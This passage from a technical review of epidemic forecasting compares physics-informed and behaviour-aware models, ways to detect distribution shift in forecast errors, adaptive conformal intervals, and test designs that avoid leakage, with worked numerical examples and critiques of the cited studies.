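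EpiNode's estimates of its rates are less reliable than its forecasts. On a complete simulated series with varying rates, it identified the direction of change correctly 67% of the time for β, 51% for γ and 41% for δ. Guessing would be right about half the time. EpiNode also gives no prediction intervals, so its coverage cannot be measured.

### The same equations with and without a network

Rama and colleagues compared a PINN with a mechanistic model that uses the same equations. Both divide the population into 16 age groups and extend SEIR with deaths and a delay in reporting them. Both assume that the basic reproduction number R0, the reproduction number when nobody is immune, stays constant throughout the epidemic. Every week, both re-estimate R0 from all the data so far, with more weight on recent weeks, and forecast the next four weeks.

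The PINN and the mechanistic model differ in how they solve and fit the equations. The team trained the PINN on simulated epidemics with many values of R0, so that it can solve the equations for any value without further training. A statistical search then finds the values of R0 that best fit the observed counts. The mechanistic model instead runs many simulations that include chance and keeps those that come close to the data.

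The team tested both on two simulated epidemics and on weekly COVID-19 deaths in London's first wave, from February to July 2020:

| | Simulated, R0 = 1.5 | Simulated, R0 = 2.0 | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative WIS, PINN | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.63 |
| Relative WIS, mechanistic model | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3.88 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, PINN | 55% | 32% | 39% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, mechanistic model | 100% | 100% | 44% |
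| Coverage of 90% intervals, persistence | 58% | 59% | 79% |

On the simulated epidemics, both models did far better than persistence, and the mechanistic model was the more accurate of the two. These epidemics came from the same equations that the models use, so the test measures how well the models forecast when their assumptions are correct.

Even then, the PINN's intervals were much too narrow because they included only the uncertainty about R0. After many weeks of data, R0 is known quite precisely, but the next weekly count can still fall about 10% above or below the curve because of the noise the team added. The mechanistic model's intervals were too wide, sometimes reaching four to six times the actual count early in the epidemic.

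#### What went wrong in London

The PINN had a lower WIS than the mechanistic model in London, but its WIS was 2.6 times that of persistence. During the growth phase and around the peak, both models forecast about twice the actual number of deaths one week ahead and four to seven times the actual number three or four weeks ahead.

The models had no term for the lockdown in late March or for people's own precautions. With a constant R0, a wave can end only when enough people have become immune. The team limited R0 to between 1.3 and 3. Even at 1.3, infections in a simple SIR model keep rising until about 23% of the population has caught the disease. The age groups change that figure somewhat, but however well R0 was estimated, neither model could represent a wave that ended early because people met less often.

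Rama and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the neural network is more flexible when an epidemic departs from the equations. That seems doubtful, because the network had learned to reproduce those equations and had never trained on London's data. The difference more likely comes from the fitting methods. When the team fitted both models to only the last five weeks, with equal weights, the PINN's errors fell by 5% to 16% and the coverage of its 90% intervals rose from 39% to 62%, while the mechanistic model's results hardly changed.

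The London results also come from only 66 overlapping forecasts of one wave. The two models' coverage, 39% and 44%, differs by just three forecasts. These results are weak evidence that PINNs do better on real epidemics, but they clearly show that correct equations for infection are not enough when behaviour changes.

### Adding behaviour to the equations

*SL-BiLEM* adds the missing terms. It starts from the SEIR equations and calculates the transmission rate on each day as a product:

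```
β(t) = β0 × policy × media × compliance
```

Each of the last three factors equals 1 − ρ × x, where x is the strength of the influence, from 0 to 1, and ρ is the largest reduction it can cause. With the paper's default settings, ρ for policy is 0.5, β0 is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. If the government moves from advice (strictness 0.3) to a lockdown (strictness 0.9), the policy factor falls from 0.85 to 0.55. If nearly everyone is susceptible and the other factors stay at 1, the reproduction number falls from 2.55 to 1.65. The forecast changes on the day of the lockdown, before any case count reflects it.

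A small neural network estimates compliance from the last seven days of cases and the strictness of the policy. The team requires that compliance never fall when risk rises, that it change smoothly, and that its effect on transmission change by only a limited amount each day. They chose these restrictions because they should still hold under a new policy.

#### The lockdown test

To test this, the team trained several models on 20 days with no strict measures and had them forecast the next 15 days, which began with a sudden lockdown:

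| Model | RMSE without the shift | RMSE under lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| TCN, a purely data-driven network | 7.3 | 90.9 |
| EARTH, a neural ODE with epidemic structure | 8.9 | 34.2 |
| SEIR with a fixed policy effect | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| SL-BiLEM | 7.1 | 10.9 |

The simple SEIR model avoids most of TCN's error. It has a term for the policy but no learned compliance function. SL-BiLEM halves the remaining error. These results support the argument that equations help when they include a term for the process that changes.

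The test was also easier for the two models that receive the strictness of the lockdown as an input. A fairer comparison would give TCN this input too, although it would have to extrapolate to 0.9 from values of at most 0.3. The two models also benefit from being given the size of the policy effect, ρ. The paper sets ρ in advance instead of having the model learn it from cases, so the forecast depends on someone choosing a realistic value before any lockdown has happened.

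The paper reports that the shift raised TCN's error by 1,142% and SL-BiLEM's by 53%, but these increases may not measure the effect of the shift alone. The errors without the shift are identical to those from the paper's ordinary test on an Illinois school district, and the paper does not identify the outbreak that contained the lockdown, so the errors with and without the shift may come from different data.

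#### Three small outbreaks

On real outbreaks, SL-BiLEM had the lowest error for the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* in 2020 (34.2, against 38.3 for TCN) and for influenza at a British boarding school in 1978 (3.7 against 9.8). But both records cover only 14 days, and policy did not change during either. The ship was under quarantine from the first day of the data, and the school took no formal measures.

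Only the Illinois data, with 47 observations from spring 2022, include changes in policy. On these data, a simple SEIR model that reduces transmission when cases pass a threshold did slightly better than SL-BiLEM (an error of 6.9 versus 7.1). None of these tests included a persistence baseline.

The learned compliance function also became outdated. When the team applied it to a slightly later period in Illinois without refitting it, the error was 20% higher than with a new fit. For a more distant period, it was 58% higher, so people's reaction to risk evidently changed in less than three months. Ignoring compliance was still worse, raising the error by 132%.

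Forecasting also requires information about policy. SL-BiLEM uses a language model to extract policy dates and strictness values from official documents, whereas PandemicLLM uses one to make the forecast itself. SL-BiLEM's forecast error was 14% higher with the automatically extracted values than with careful hand annotation, and 116% higher with no policy information. The equations therefore work well only with the right input for the term that changes.

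### CAPE: learning from simulations and other diseases

In pretraining, the model learns from so many epidemics that a new one may resemble some of them. This means no one has to specify in advance which term in the epidemic equations will change during the outbreak. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in CAPE.

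Most of CAPE's training data come from a program that builds random epidemic models. Every model has susceptible and infectious people, and the program can add ten other compartments, such as vaccinated, quarantined or hospitalised people. It chooses among 28 rules for how people move between compartments and draws an R0 between 1.1 and 18. Half the models have a seasonal cycle. The program then simulates an epidemic and adds noise to the counts.

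CAPE reads each series in blocks of four time steps, about a month, and learns to predict the next block. Simulated data also let it learn from compartments that real surveillance does not record. A second stage continues the training on data from seven real diseases.

This variety should keep CAPE from learning a rule that works for only one growth rate.

#### Results on 17 diseases

The team tested CAPE on historical US records of 17 diseases, including measles, smallpox, tuberculosis and influenza. CAPE made zero-shot forecasts, meaning it had no training on the test series, while the competing networks were trained on the first 30% of each series. The team fitted ARIMA and SIR separately to each sample.

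The first column of results below comes from the paper, and the second is the average of its results for the other 16 diseases:

| Model | Mean squared error, 17 diseases | Without influenza |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE, simulations and real diseases | 0.154 | 0.137 |
| CAPE, simulations only | 0.161 | 0.143 |
| ARIMA | 0.235 | 0.142 |
| SIR | 0.427 | 0.429 |
| GRU | 0.464 | 0.470 |
| PEM, a network pretrained on real diseases | 0.851 | 0.872 |

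CAPE's average error was 34% lower than ARIMA's, but nearly all of that advantage came from influenza, on which ARIMA did exceptionally badly. Without influenza, the full version of CAPE had an average error only 4% lower than ARIMA's, and the version trained on simulations alone performed as well as ARIMA. CAPE's error on influenza was 0.435. Four models trained on influenza data did better, and the best was EpiDeep, with an error of 0.261.

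Matching ARIMA on unfamiliar diseases is still a useful result for a neural network, because the other networks did much worse. Some of them may have done badly because the first 30% of a series was too short or out of date, as in the Ontario study. PEM's poor score is harder to interpret because, according to Liu and colleagues, its complete code is not public.

#### Were the test diseases new to the model?

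The version trained only on simulations used no data from real outbreaks, so all 17 test diseases were new to it. The paper's main text does not name the seven diseases used to train the version with a second stage, and some of them could be among the 17. If so, that version's forecasts would be a weaker test of performance on unseen diseases. The simulation-only version is therefore the safer measure of what pretraining achieves, and its average error was only slightly higher than that of the two-stage version.

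A disease can also be new to a model without any change in conditions. Measles, for example, may follow a steady pattern that resembles many of the model's simulations. The start of vaccination would be a real change, and the team reports that CAPE did especially well on diseases with a vaccine. Its error was 25% lower than the best competitor's for polio, but only 10% lower for measles. These are averages over the whole test period, so they don't show how well CAPE forecast the years when vaccination began.

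The team also compared CAPE with general time-series models pretrained on data from many fields. CAPE detected 87% of outbreaks, compared with 74% for Moirai, one of those models. It also underestimated fewer peaks than Moirai, though still more than half (55% compared with 67%). Pretraining on epidemics thus seems to help with surges.

#### Does the training set need to contain something similar?

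One experiment suggests that pretraining on a variety of diseases helps more than pretraining on similar ones. The team grouped the diseases into four sets by the similarity of their epidemic curves, then pretrained models on the same amount of data from different sets. The mean squared error was 0.338 when the training data came from the same set as the test disease, 0.324 when they came from the other sets, and 0.309 when they came from all four.

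The differences are small, and diseases in different groups still share basic features such as exponential growth and decline after a peak. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can forecast a kind of change that never appears in its training data.

CAPE's simulations leave out several such changes. Vaccination, quarantine and waning immunity are among the 28 rules, but a new variant replacing an older one is not. The paper describes only one change over time in the transmission rate itself, the seasonal cycle. Once a new variant has raised the growth rate for a few weeks, CAPE may match the faster growth to patterns from other simulations. Before that, nothing in its inputs or training would indicate that the rise was coming.

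It is also unclear whether CAPE would widen its intervals at such a time. To estimate uncertainty, it makes 50 forecasts, each with a random selection of compartments switched off, and measures their spread. The spread correlated with the size of the errors (0.68), which Liu and colleagues treat as evidence of good calibration. But the correlation would be the same if every interval were ten times too narrow. The paper would need to report coverage to show that the intervals are reliable.

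### Changes in reporting

Neither remedy, as these studies used it, deals with a sudden reporting change. The equations in EpiNode and SL-BiLEM describe how infections spread, but not whom hospitals test. If hospitals started to test everyone they admit, the models would probably fit the jump in recorded admissions by raising the transmission rate. The model Rama and colleagues used for London includes a reporting delay, but the delay stays constant within each forecast.

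CAPE's simulations add random noise to the counts, which trains the model to ignore brief fluctuations. But a new testing rule raises the counts permanently, and CAPE could easily wrongly treat the jump as the start of a wave. Researchers could add such changes to the simulations, or add a testing rate to the equations. They would then need data on the number of tests to distinguish a change in testing from a change in transmission.

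## Detecting that conditions have changed and correcting forecasts

Forecasters need a way to detect from the data when a hospital adopts a new testing rule or a new variant takes over, because epidemic equations and pretraining do not show when this happens. They also need a way to adjust their forecasts until they can refit the model.

For example, the forecaster from the simulated epidemics predicts that admissions will grow by a factor of 1.2 a week, but a new variant raises the factor to 1.6. The state records 100 admissions in week 0, the last week of the old growth, and then 160, 256 and 410 in the next three weeks. An alarm could monitor the model's inputs, its errors, or the disagreement among several models.

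### Tests on the inputs

A two-sample test can compare the training inputs with the latest inputs and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. In week 0, no test on past admissions can raise an alarm, because the variant has not affected them yet. In week 1, the latest growth factor is 1.6. Suppose all 40 growth factors in the training data are lower. If nothing had changed, the newest of the 41 values would be the highest only one time in 41. After week 2, the two newest values are the two highest of 42, which would happen by chance one time in 861. A strict test would therefore raise the alarm in week 2.

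This calculation treats the weeks as independent. Growth is usually similar from one week to the next, so two high values in a row are weaker evidence than they seem.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell old weeks from recent ones. If it does clearly better than chance on weeks it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. A classifier can detect unusual combinations, such as rising mobility with falling cases, even when each input looks normal on its own.

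Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared methods for detecting changes in data, using datasets they had deliberately altered. A two-sample test worked best when they first used a pretrained classifier to reduce each example to a few numbers. Classifiers that separate old data from new were more useful for working out what had changed and whether the change was harmful. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats some of these experiments on images, with between 10 and 10,000 new examples per test. A single state produces only 52 weekly observations a year. Pooling 50 states gives 50 observations a week, but these contain less information than 50 independent ones because a new variant or a holiday affects many states at once.

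Input tests can miss a pure concept shift because, as *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* points out, they detect a change in outcomes only through its indirect effect on the inputs. In the example, this effect appears quickly because each week's admissions become an input for the next forecast. But if a model predicts admissions from reported cases alone, a fall in admissions per case does not change its inputs.

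False alarms are common because epidemic data change all the time. A classifier can easily tell December from July, and an ordinary large wave can look new even when the model forecasts it well. Repeated testing adds more false alarms, since a weekly test at the 5% level gives two or three a year in each state even when nothing has changed.

An input that changes before admissions do can give an earlier warning. For example, EpiEvolve's variant trigger uses surveillance data on the dominant variant. Such an alarm may come before week 0, but it does not show how much faster admissions will grow.

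### Running totals of forecast errors

A single large error may be bad luck, while several errors in the same direction suggest a change. The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up:

```
z(t) = (outcome − forecast) / usual size of the error
S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)
alarm when S(t) > h
```

The usual size is the standard deviation of the errors in normal times. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps small errors from adding up, and h is the alarm threshold. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 4 or 5.

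Suppose the usual error is 15% of the forecast and h is 4. With a growth factor of 1.6, admissions exceed each one-week forecast by 33%, so z is 2.22 and the total rises by 1.72 a week. The table also shows two smaller changes and leaves out chance variation:

| New growth factor | Excess over the forecast | Added to S each week | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 33% | 1.72 | Week 3 |
| 1.4 | 17% | 0.61 | Week 7 |
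| 1.3 | 8% | 0.06 | Week 73 |

The smallest change goes almost undetected, although it matters for planning. At a growth factor of 1.3, admissions exceed a four-week forecast by 38%.

Monitoring the four-week forecasts directly would detect this change sooner, but forecasters have to wait longer for the outcomes. The outcome of a forecast made in week 0 isn't known until week 4. Earlier forecasts can be checked before then, but only part of their four weeks falls in the new period, so their errors are smaller at first. If the usual four-week error is 30%, the alarm for a growth factor of 1.3 comes in week 8.

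The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative that measures each error e(t) against the average error so far:

```
m(t) = m(t−1) + e(t) − average error so far − d
alarm when m(t) − lowest m so far > L
```

Here d is the allowance and L is the threshold. This version suits a model whose forecasts have always been somewhat too low, because the usual bias does not add to the total. But slow changes are harder to detect, because they also move the average.

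Error tests respond to any shift that makes the forecasts worse, but not to harmless changes in the inputs. They do not identify the cause, but the pattern of errors can help. Suppose hospitals start to test everyone they admit, and recorded admissions jump by 43% in one week. The CUSUM total rises to 2.4, below the threshold, and falls back to zero over five weeks because growth from the new level is normal. A more contagious variant, by contrast, produces an error every week until someone refits the model.

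With these settings and independent, normally distributed errors, the test gives a false alarm about once in 340 weeks, or about once every seven weeks across 50 states. Real forecast errors tend to come in runs, which makes false alarms more frequent. Late holiday reports and first counts that hospitals later revise can also cause them. The formula above detects only forecasts that are too low. Forecasters need a second total for forecasts that are too high, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

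### Disagreement among models

When several models forecast the same week, a wide spread among their predictions can be a sign that the forecast is unreliable. Forecasters can calculate this spread without waiting for the outcome.

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model proposes epidemic policies and a neural network predicts their effects. To test whether disagreement between forecasts indicates error, the researchers trained the network five times from different random starting points and compared the spread of the five forecasts with the actual error. The rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean that ranking forecasts by spread gives the same order as ranking them by error. The spread is therefore useful for ranking forecasts by reliability.

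The spread is less useful for building intervals. Memon and colleagues found that the 95% intervals they derived from it contained only about 68% of outcomes, and they advise against reading the spread as a calibrated interval.

The correlation also does not show that the spread widens when conditions change. The network forecasts 12 weeks by feeding each week's output back in as the next input, so spread and error probably both grow with the horizon, which alone could produce a high correlation. The main text does not specify which of three datasets the correlation comes from, and only one of them contains real epidemics. For that dataset, the team trained the network on data from December 2020 to September 2021 and tested it on the Omicron wave.

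Models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. In week 0 of the example, five networks might forecast 118, 119, 120, 121 and 122 admissions for the following week, when the actual number will be 160. Different starting points lead to different forecasts mainly where the training data don't determine the answer. Here the data contain many similar sequences, all followed by growth at the old rate, so every network has learned nearly the same wrong answer. The spread of their forecasts doesn't include this shared error.

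Once the inputs include the count of 160, the networks may disagree because they have learned different rules for unfamiliar growth. Disagreement is therefore mainly a test for covariate shift. Like an input test, it can miss a concept shift while the inputs look familiar. One faulty model, or different assumptions about a coming policy, can cause false alarms. False alarms are also likely near an ordinary peak, when some models project further growth and others a decline.

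Forecasters can combine these signs to choose a response. If the inputs are unusual but the errors are normal, forecasters can keep the model unchanged. If unusual errors persist, they should refit the model on recent weeks. After a single jump in the errors, they should ask the hospitals about reporting.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

Refitting requires data from the new period. Until forecasters have enough, they can at least widen their intervals, using conformal prediction to calculate the width. The standard method finds the error size that 90% of past forecasts did not exceed. If that is 25% of the forecast, the next 90% interval extends 25% above and below the forecast. This works with any model, including a neural network, because it uses only the model's forecasts and their errors.

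The standard method guarantees 90% coverage only if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new variant of the pathogen breaks this assumption because large errors then come one after another.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the interval after every outcome:

```
a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a* − miss)
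```

The target miss rate is a*, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The level a(t) sets the interval's width. At 0.10, the interval is as wide as the error that 90% of past forecasts stayed within, and at 0.01, the error that 99% stayed within. The step size g controls how strongly the method reacts.

With a* = 0.1 and g = 0.05, a miss changes a by 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.045. Three misses in a row lower a from 0.10 to 0.055, then to 0.01, then to −0.035. A negative a would require an interval covering more than 100% of past errors. No finite interval can do this, so the method gives an unbounded one. A hit raises a by only 0.005, so it takes nine hits to undo one miss.

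In the variant example, admissions exceed the one-week forecast by 33.3% every week. If past errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15%, the intervals would develop as follows:

| Week | a | Interval above and below the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 24.7% | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 28.8% | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 38.6% | Hit |
| 4 | 0.015 | 36.5% | Hit |
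| 5 | 0.020 | 34.9% | Hit |
| 6 | 0.025 | 33.6% | Hit |
| 7 | 0.030 | 32.6% | Miss |
| 8 | −0.015 | Unbounded | Hit |

The method's intervals miss the outcome in the first two weeks, when a warning would be most valuable. The interval misses again in week 7 because it narrowed after containing the outcome in weeks 3 to 6, even though the forecast errors were as large as before. If no past error had been as large as 33%, the week 3 interval would have missed too, and the next seven or more intervals would have been unbounded.

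The table assumes that nobody updates the forecaster or the collection of past errors. Gibbs and Candès recommend updating both regularly, which would add the new, larger errors to the collection. For four-week forecasts, each correction also has to wait four weeks for the outcome.

#### What the guarantee covers

Gibbs and Candès prove a guarantee that holds however the data change. If a starts at 0.1, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from the target by at most (0.9 + g)/(g × T), which is 19/T when g = 0.05. A year of weekly forecasts could therefore miss up to 47% of the time and still meet the guarantee. The limit falls to one percentage point only after 1,900 weeks, or more than 36 years.

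Exact long-run coverage does not ensure coverage in the weeks when conditions change, because misses can cluster in those weeks, as they did in FluSight. A method could reach 90% coverage by giving an unbounded interval in nine weeks out of every ten and an empty interval in the tenth. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, acknowledge a similar criticism, that good coverage may come from intervals that are alternately too wide and too narrow.

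In their 2021 experiments, Gibbs and Candès used a step size of g = 0.005, which keeps the intervals stable, but at that setting it would take 23 misses in a row to bring a from 0.10 to below zero. The best step size depends on how quickly conditions change, which forecasters do not know in advance. The 2022 method runs several step sizes side by side and favours those that have done well recently. Gibbs and Candès report that it adapted well to shifts in COVID-19 case counts.

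### Conformal prediction for COVID-19 deaths

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) avoids the unbounded intervals by adjusting the width directly. In the simplest version, each miss adds a fixed amount to the width and each hit subtracts a smaller one. In the variant example, the paper's usual step size, a tenth of the largest recent error, would widen the interval by about three percentage points after each miss. The interval would reach the outcome in week 4, a week later than with the adaptive method, but would stay bounded.

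The full method adds two parts. The first adjusts the intervals more strongly as misses accumulate. The second, called a scorecaster, is a separate model that predicts how large the forecaster's next error will be. If it predicts a large error from other data, it can widen the interval before the first miss.

They tested this on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble's forecasts of deaths in California four weeks ahead, from late 2020 to late 2022. The scorecaster used recent cases, deaths and ensemble errors from all 50 states. These are the results for 80% intervals:

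| | Hub ensemble | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, whole period | 82% | 86% |
| Coverage, ten weeks in winter 2020–21 | 20% | 70% |
| Longest run of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Average width of interval, deaths | 625 | 858 |

Over the whole period, the ensemble's coverage was slightly better than its target. But it missed eight of ten weeks in the winter wave, when it kept forecasting too few deaths. By a rough count, those eight misses were almost half of its total over two years.

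Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that most of the ensemble's member models ignored links between states, although the winter wave hit most states at about the same time. Disagreement among models cannot reveal a shared error like this. The scorecaster could use the ensemble's errors in other states to adjust the intervals for California.

The corrected intervals still missed the actual number of deaths in three of the ten weeks, and they were 37% wider on average than the original ensemble's. The team compared the correction only with that ensemble, so it is unclear how much of the gain they could have got by widening every interval by 37%. The test was also retrospective and concerned deaths, which rising cases signal early. Angelopoulos and colleagues report similar improvements in other states, but warn that a scorecaster can make intervals worse when the errors follow no pattern.

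#### Newer methods

Li and Rodríguez (2024), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, replace the update rule with a neural network that predicts the size of the next error from past errors and other data, such as mobility. They argue that earlier adaptive methods react only to past errors.

Methods that adjust each interval level separately can produce a 50% interval that extends beyond the 80% one, and the CDC does not accept such forecasts. In Li and Rodríguez's experiments, some of the earlier methods never produced a valid set of intervals. Their network includes a penalty for intervals that cross in this way, and they report that it was the only method with both good calibration and consistent intervals.

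Their training procedure still aims for average coverage. When the recent miss rate is at or below the target, one of its penalties is smaller if the next week's interval misses. Other penalties counteract this, but it shows that intervals can have good average coverage and still be unreliable in a particular week.

Health agencies can also watch for change by estimating the current reproduction number, if the uncertainty around the estimate is realistic. If the uncertainty is understated, a rise above 1 could easily be a false alarm. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) reports that in a simulated influenza epidemic, a standard 95% band contained the true value only 51% of the time. With a conformal band, actual coverage differed from stated coverage by an average of four percentage points.

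*TREA-Net* (2026) applies a related method to dengue forecasts eight weeks ahead, using recent errors to update the prediction intervals. In four regions of Malaysia and Mexico chosen as illustrations, the 90% intervals contained nearly all outcomes, but these examples don't show how the intervals perform when transmission suddenly changes.

### Telling a model when a policy changes

Sometimes a change doesn't need to be detected because a government has announced its date. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, tested whether a pretrained model can use such a date without retraining. In-context learning means a model adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

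They first trained transformers on artificial sequences in which the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed partway through. The models received different information about the date of the change:

| Information | First forecast after the change | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date, in advance | About as good as a forecast without any data | Improve as new data arrive |
| Exact date, one step after the change | Error almost ten times as large | Immediately match the model told in advance |
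| No exact date | Error almost ten times as large | Need several more observations to recover |

Without the date of the change, the models performed about as well as Bayesian model averaging, the best possible strategy in this setting. That strategy makes a forecast for each possible date and weights the forecasts by how well each date fits the data. Even the best strategy needs some data from after the change to detect it, so any alarm will have some delay.

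An alarm one step after the change would still have prevented several steps of poor forecasts. The first error would probably be smaller in an epidemic, because the new rule in these sequences was unrelated to the old one, whereas a new variant changes the rate of spread but still infects people through contact.

Dudley and colleagues then used data on infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021. Each test series covered 30 time steps around a known policy change, and the model received series from other policy changes as examples. One version also received the distance in time to the change. The model forecast the next three steps.

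Giving the model the date of the policy change reduced the mean absolute error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. These forecasts extended past the change, and a model without the date continued the old trend. The advantage faded afterwards, as the data began to reflect the new policy.

Every version of the model, including the one without the date, also received the expected direction of the change in cases, so the 25% measures what the date adds to that information. In practice, someone would have to predict the direction, which can be difficult when a policy has several effects. The examples could also include policy changes that happened after the one in the test, which a live forecaster would not have.

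A new variant arrives without an announced date, so this method would need an uncertain estimate of the date from sequencing data. It could be more useful for planned reporting changes, such as a new case definition, because health agencies usually know when the change will happen and whether it is likely to raise or lower reported counts.

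## Test designs that show whether a model generalises beyond its training period

In the Thai test of dated policy changes, the model's examples could include changes that happened after the forecast date. This is a form of leakage, where a model receives information in a test that it would not have in real use. The amount of leakage depends mainly on how researchers divide their data into training and test sets.

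An imaginary dataset makes the designs easier to compare. It contains weekly hospital admissions in 50 states over five seasons of 30 weeks each, or 7,500 state-weeks. After week 10 of season 4, a new variant takes over in every state within a few weeks, and it remains dominant through season 5. A network has to forecast admissions in Ohio from week 15 of season 4. From the weakest design to the strongest, it would have the following training data:

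| Design | Training data for this forecast |
|---|---|
| Random split | 80% of all state-weeks, including later ones |
| Leave-one-season-out | Seasons 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| Rolling-origin test | Everything up to week 15, with later revisions |
| Rolling-origin test with data vintages | Everything up to week 15, as published that week |
| Held-out regime | Only the weeks before the variant |
| Live forecast | Everything published so far, while the outcome is still in the future |

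### Random splits

A random split assigns 80% of the 7,500 state-weeks to the training set. For any test week in Ohio, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains Ohio's data for the week before or the week after. The training set also contains the same week for about 39 of the other 49 states. The network has therefore trained on data from the new variant's growth before it is tested on forecasting that growth. A good score shows only that the network can fill gaps in a period covered by its training data.

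Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) measured how much the train-test split affects models' scores in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*. Their models diagnose current infections from routine blood tests rather than forecast, but random splits cause the same problem. The data came from a hospital in Linz, Austria. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one, so guessing gives 0.5.

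| Test | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, including patients from 2019 | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| Random split, tested only on patients from 2020 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Trained up to October 2020, tested on November and December | 0.814 | 0.784 |

Patients from 2019 were easy to classify as uninfected, while many from 2020 had been tested for COVID-19 because doctors suspected an infection. This difference, rather than the order of the data, accounts for most of the first drop. The time order caused the second drop, which was 0.10 for gradient boosting and 0.12 for the network.

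Even that drop is not purely due to distribution shift, because the time-ordered models were trained on fewer infected patients (by a rough count, about 230, compared with about 620 in the random split). Roland and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, where they trained a gradient-boosting model on data up to October and measured its AUC in November and again in December. The two AUCs differed significantly, and the amount of training data can't explain the difference because the model was the same. They describe the December AUC as the higher one, so the test shows that one month's score can be a poor guide to the next, but it doesn't show a decline in performance. In the earlier months of the same test, the differences in AUC were not significant.

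### Leaving out one season

Leave-one-season-out testing keeps neighbouring weeks together. The network trains on four seasons and forecasts the fifth, repeating this until each season has been the test. This makes good use of the data when there are so few seasons. But when season 4 is the test, the network has trained on season 5, in which the new variant was already dominant. A good score shows that the network can forecast a new season that resembles the ones it trained on, including later ones. Dante, the statistical model that Morris and colleagues compared with their influenza networks, had the advantage of training on later seasons.

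*IDOBE* (Chou, Chiranth and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark for epidemic forecasts, has a similar weakness. It contains 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases. A program cut long records into single waves wherever the smoothed curve turned from falling to rising, kept waves of 8 to 52 weeks, and added four weeks at each end. Eleven models then forecast each test wave one to four weeks ahead as it unfolded.

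Nine of the models are neural networks. Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of the outbreaks to training, 20% to choosing settings and 20% to testing. An Omicron wave in Ohio can therefore be in the test set while Michigan's is in the training set. Two consecutive waves in the same place also share eight weeks of data. If a test wave has one wave before it and another after it in the same place, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them is in the training set.

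Chou and colleagues fitted the two statistical models only to the current wave, starting with eight weeks of data. Despite this, one of them, exponential smoothing, did best before the peak, when a forecast can give the most warning. A transformer did best after the peak, and simple feed-forward networks did consistently well in both phases.

This benchmark has the strength of scoring forecasts separately before and after the peak, but every wave has a peak, so a peak is not necessarily a regime change. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the data into single waves neglects the patterns that policy changes and new variants produce across several waves. The program also can't cut out a wave until the whole wave has been observed, whereas a live forecaster doesn't know whether a small rise is the start of one.

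### Rolling-origin tests

In a rolling-origin test, the network trains only on data up to a given week and forecasts the next four weeks. The cutoff then moves forward a week and the process repeats. A test covering seasons 3 to 5 includes both the weeks before the variant and the weeks in which the network has to adjust to it. A good score shows that the method, with regular refits, would have forecast that period well if the final data had been available at the time.

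Future information can still leak in during data preparation, for example when researchers rescale all five seasons by their overall average. It also leaks in when they fill a missing week with the midpoint between its neighbours, because the later neighbour was not yet known. Researchers also leak information if they try 20 settings and report the one that did best on the test weeks.

#### EpiCastBench

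*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the data in time order and fills gaps with the last known value, so later values don't leak in through interpolation. It contains 40 datasets on eight diseases, and 21 of the datasets cover COVID-19. Each dataset has between 4 and 107 related series, such as one for each province of a country. The benchmark compares 15 models, from persistence to large networks pretrained on general time series. For weekly data, the models forecast 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead.

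On EpiCastBench, the pretrained networks TimesFM and Chronos-2 had the lowest median errors, and persistence had the highest. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, persistence beat most teams' case forecasts, but the Hub scored prediction intervals. EpiCastBench scores only point forecasts, so the wide intervals of persistence forecasts don't improve their scores. Most of its COVID-19 series are also daily. If the last count comes from a Sunday, when many offices report few cases, a persistence forecast will be too low for the whole month. A seven-day average would have been a stronger baseline.

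EpiCastBench does not isolate regime changes either. Panja and colleagues describe their procedure as both "fixed-origin" (one forecast date per series) and "rolling-window", so it is unclear how many dates they tested. With a fixed origin, the test period would be the end of each series, so a series that ends in a quiet month would not test a change. The two US influenza series, by contrast, end in September 2020, so their last 12 weeks fall in the first summer of the COVID-19 pandemic.

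### Separating overfitting from a shift

A model can do badly on later data because conditions have shifted or because it overfitted, meaning it learned accidental details of the training data that do not recur. A study from Taiwan shows how hard it is to tell these two causes apart.

In *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning*, Kuan (2026) used a random forest, not a neural network, to forecast weekly hospital admissions for enteroviruses. Kuan trained the model on 91 weeks of data, from January 2023 to early October 2024, and tested its one-week-ahead forecasts on 11 weeks at the end of 2024. R² fell from 0.973 in training to 0.216 in the test, which Kuan attributes to continuing changes after the pandemic.

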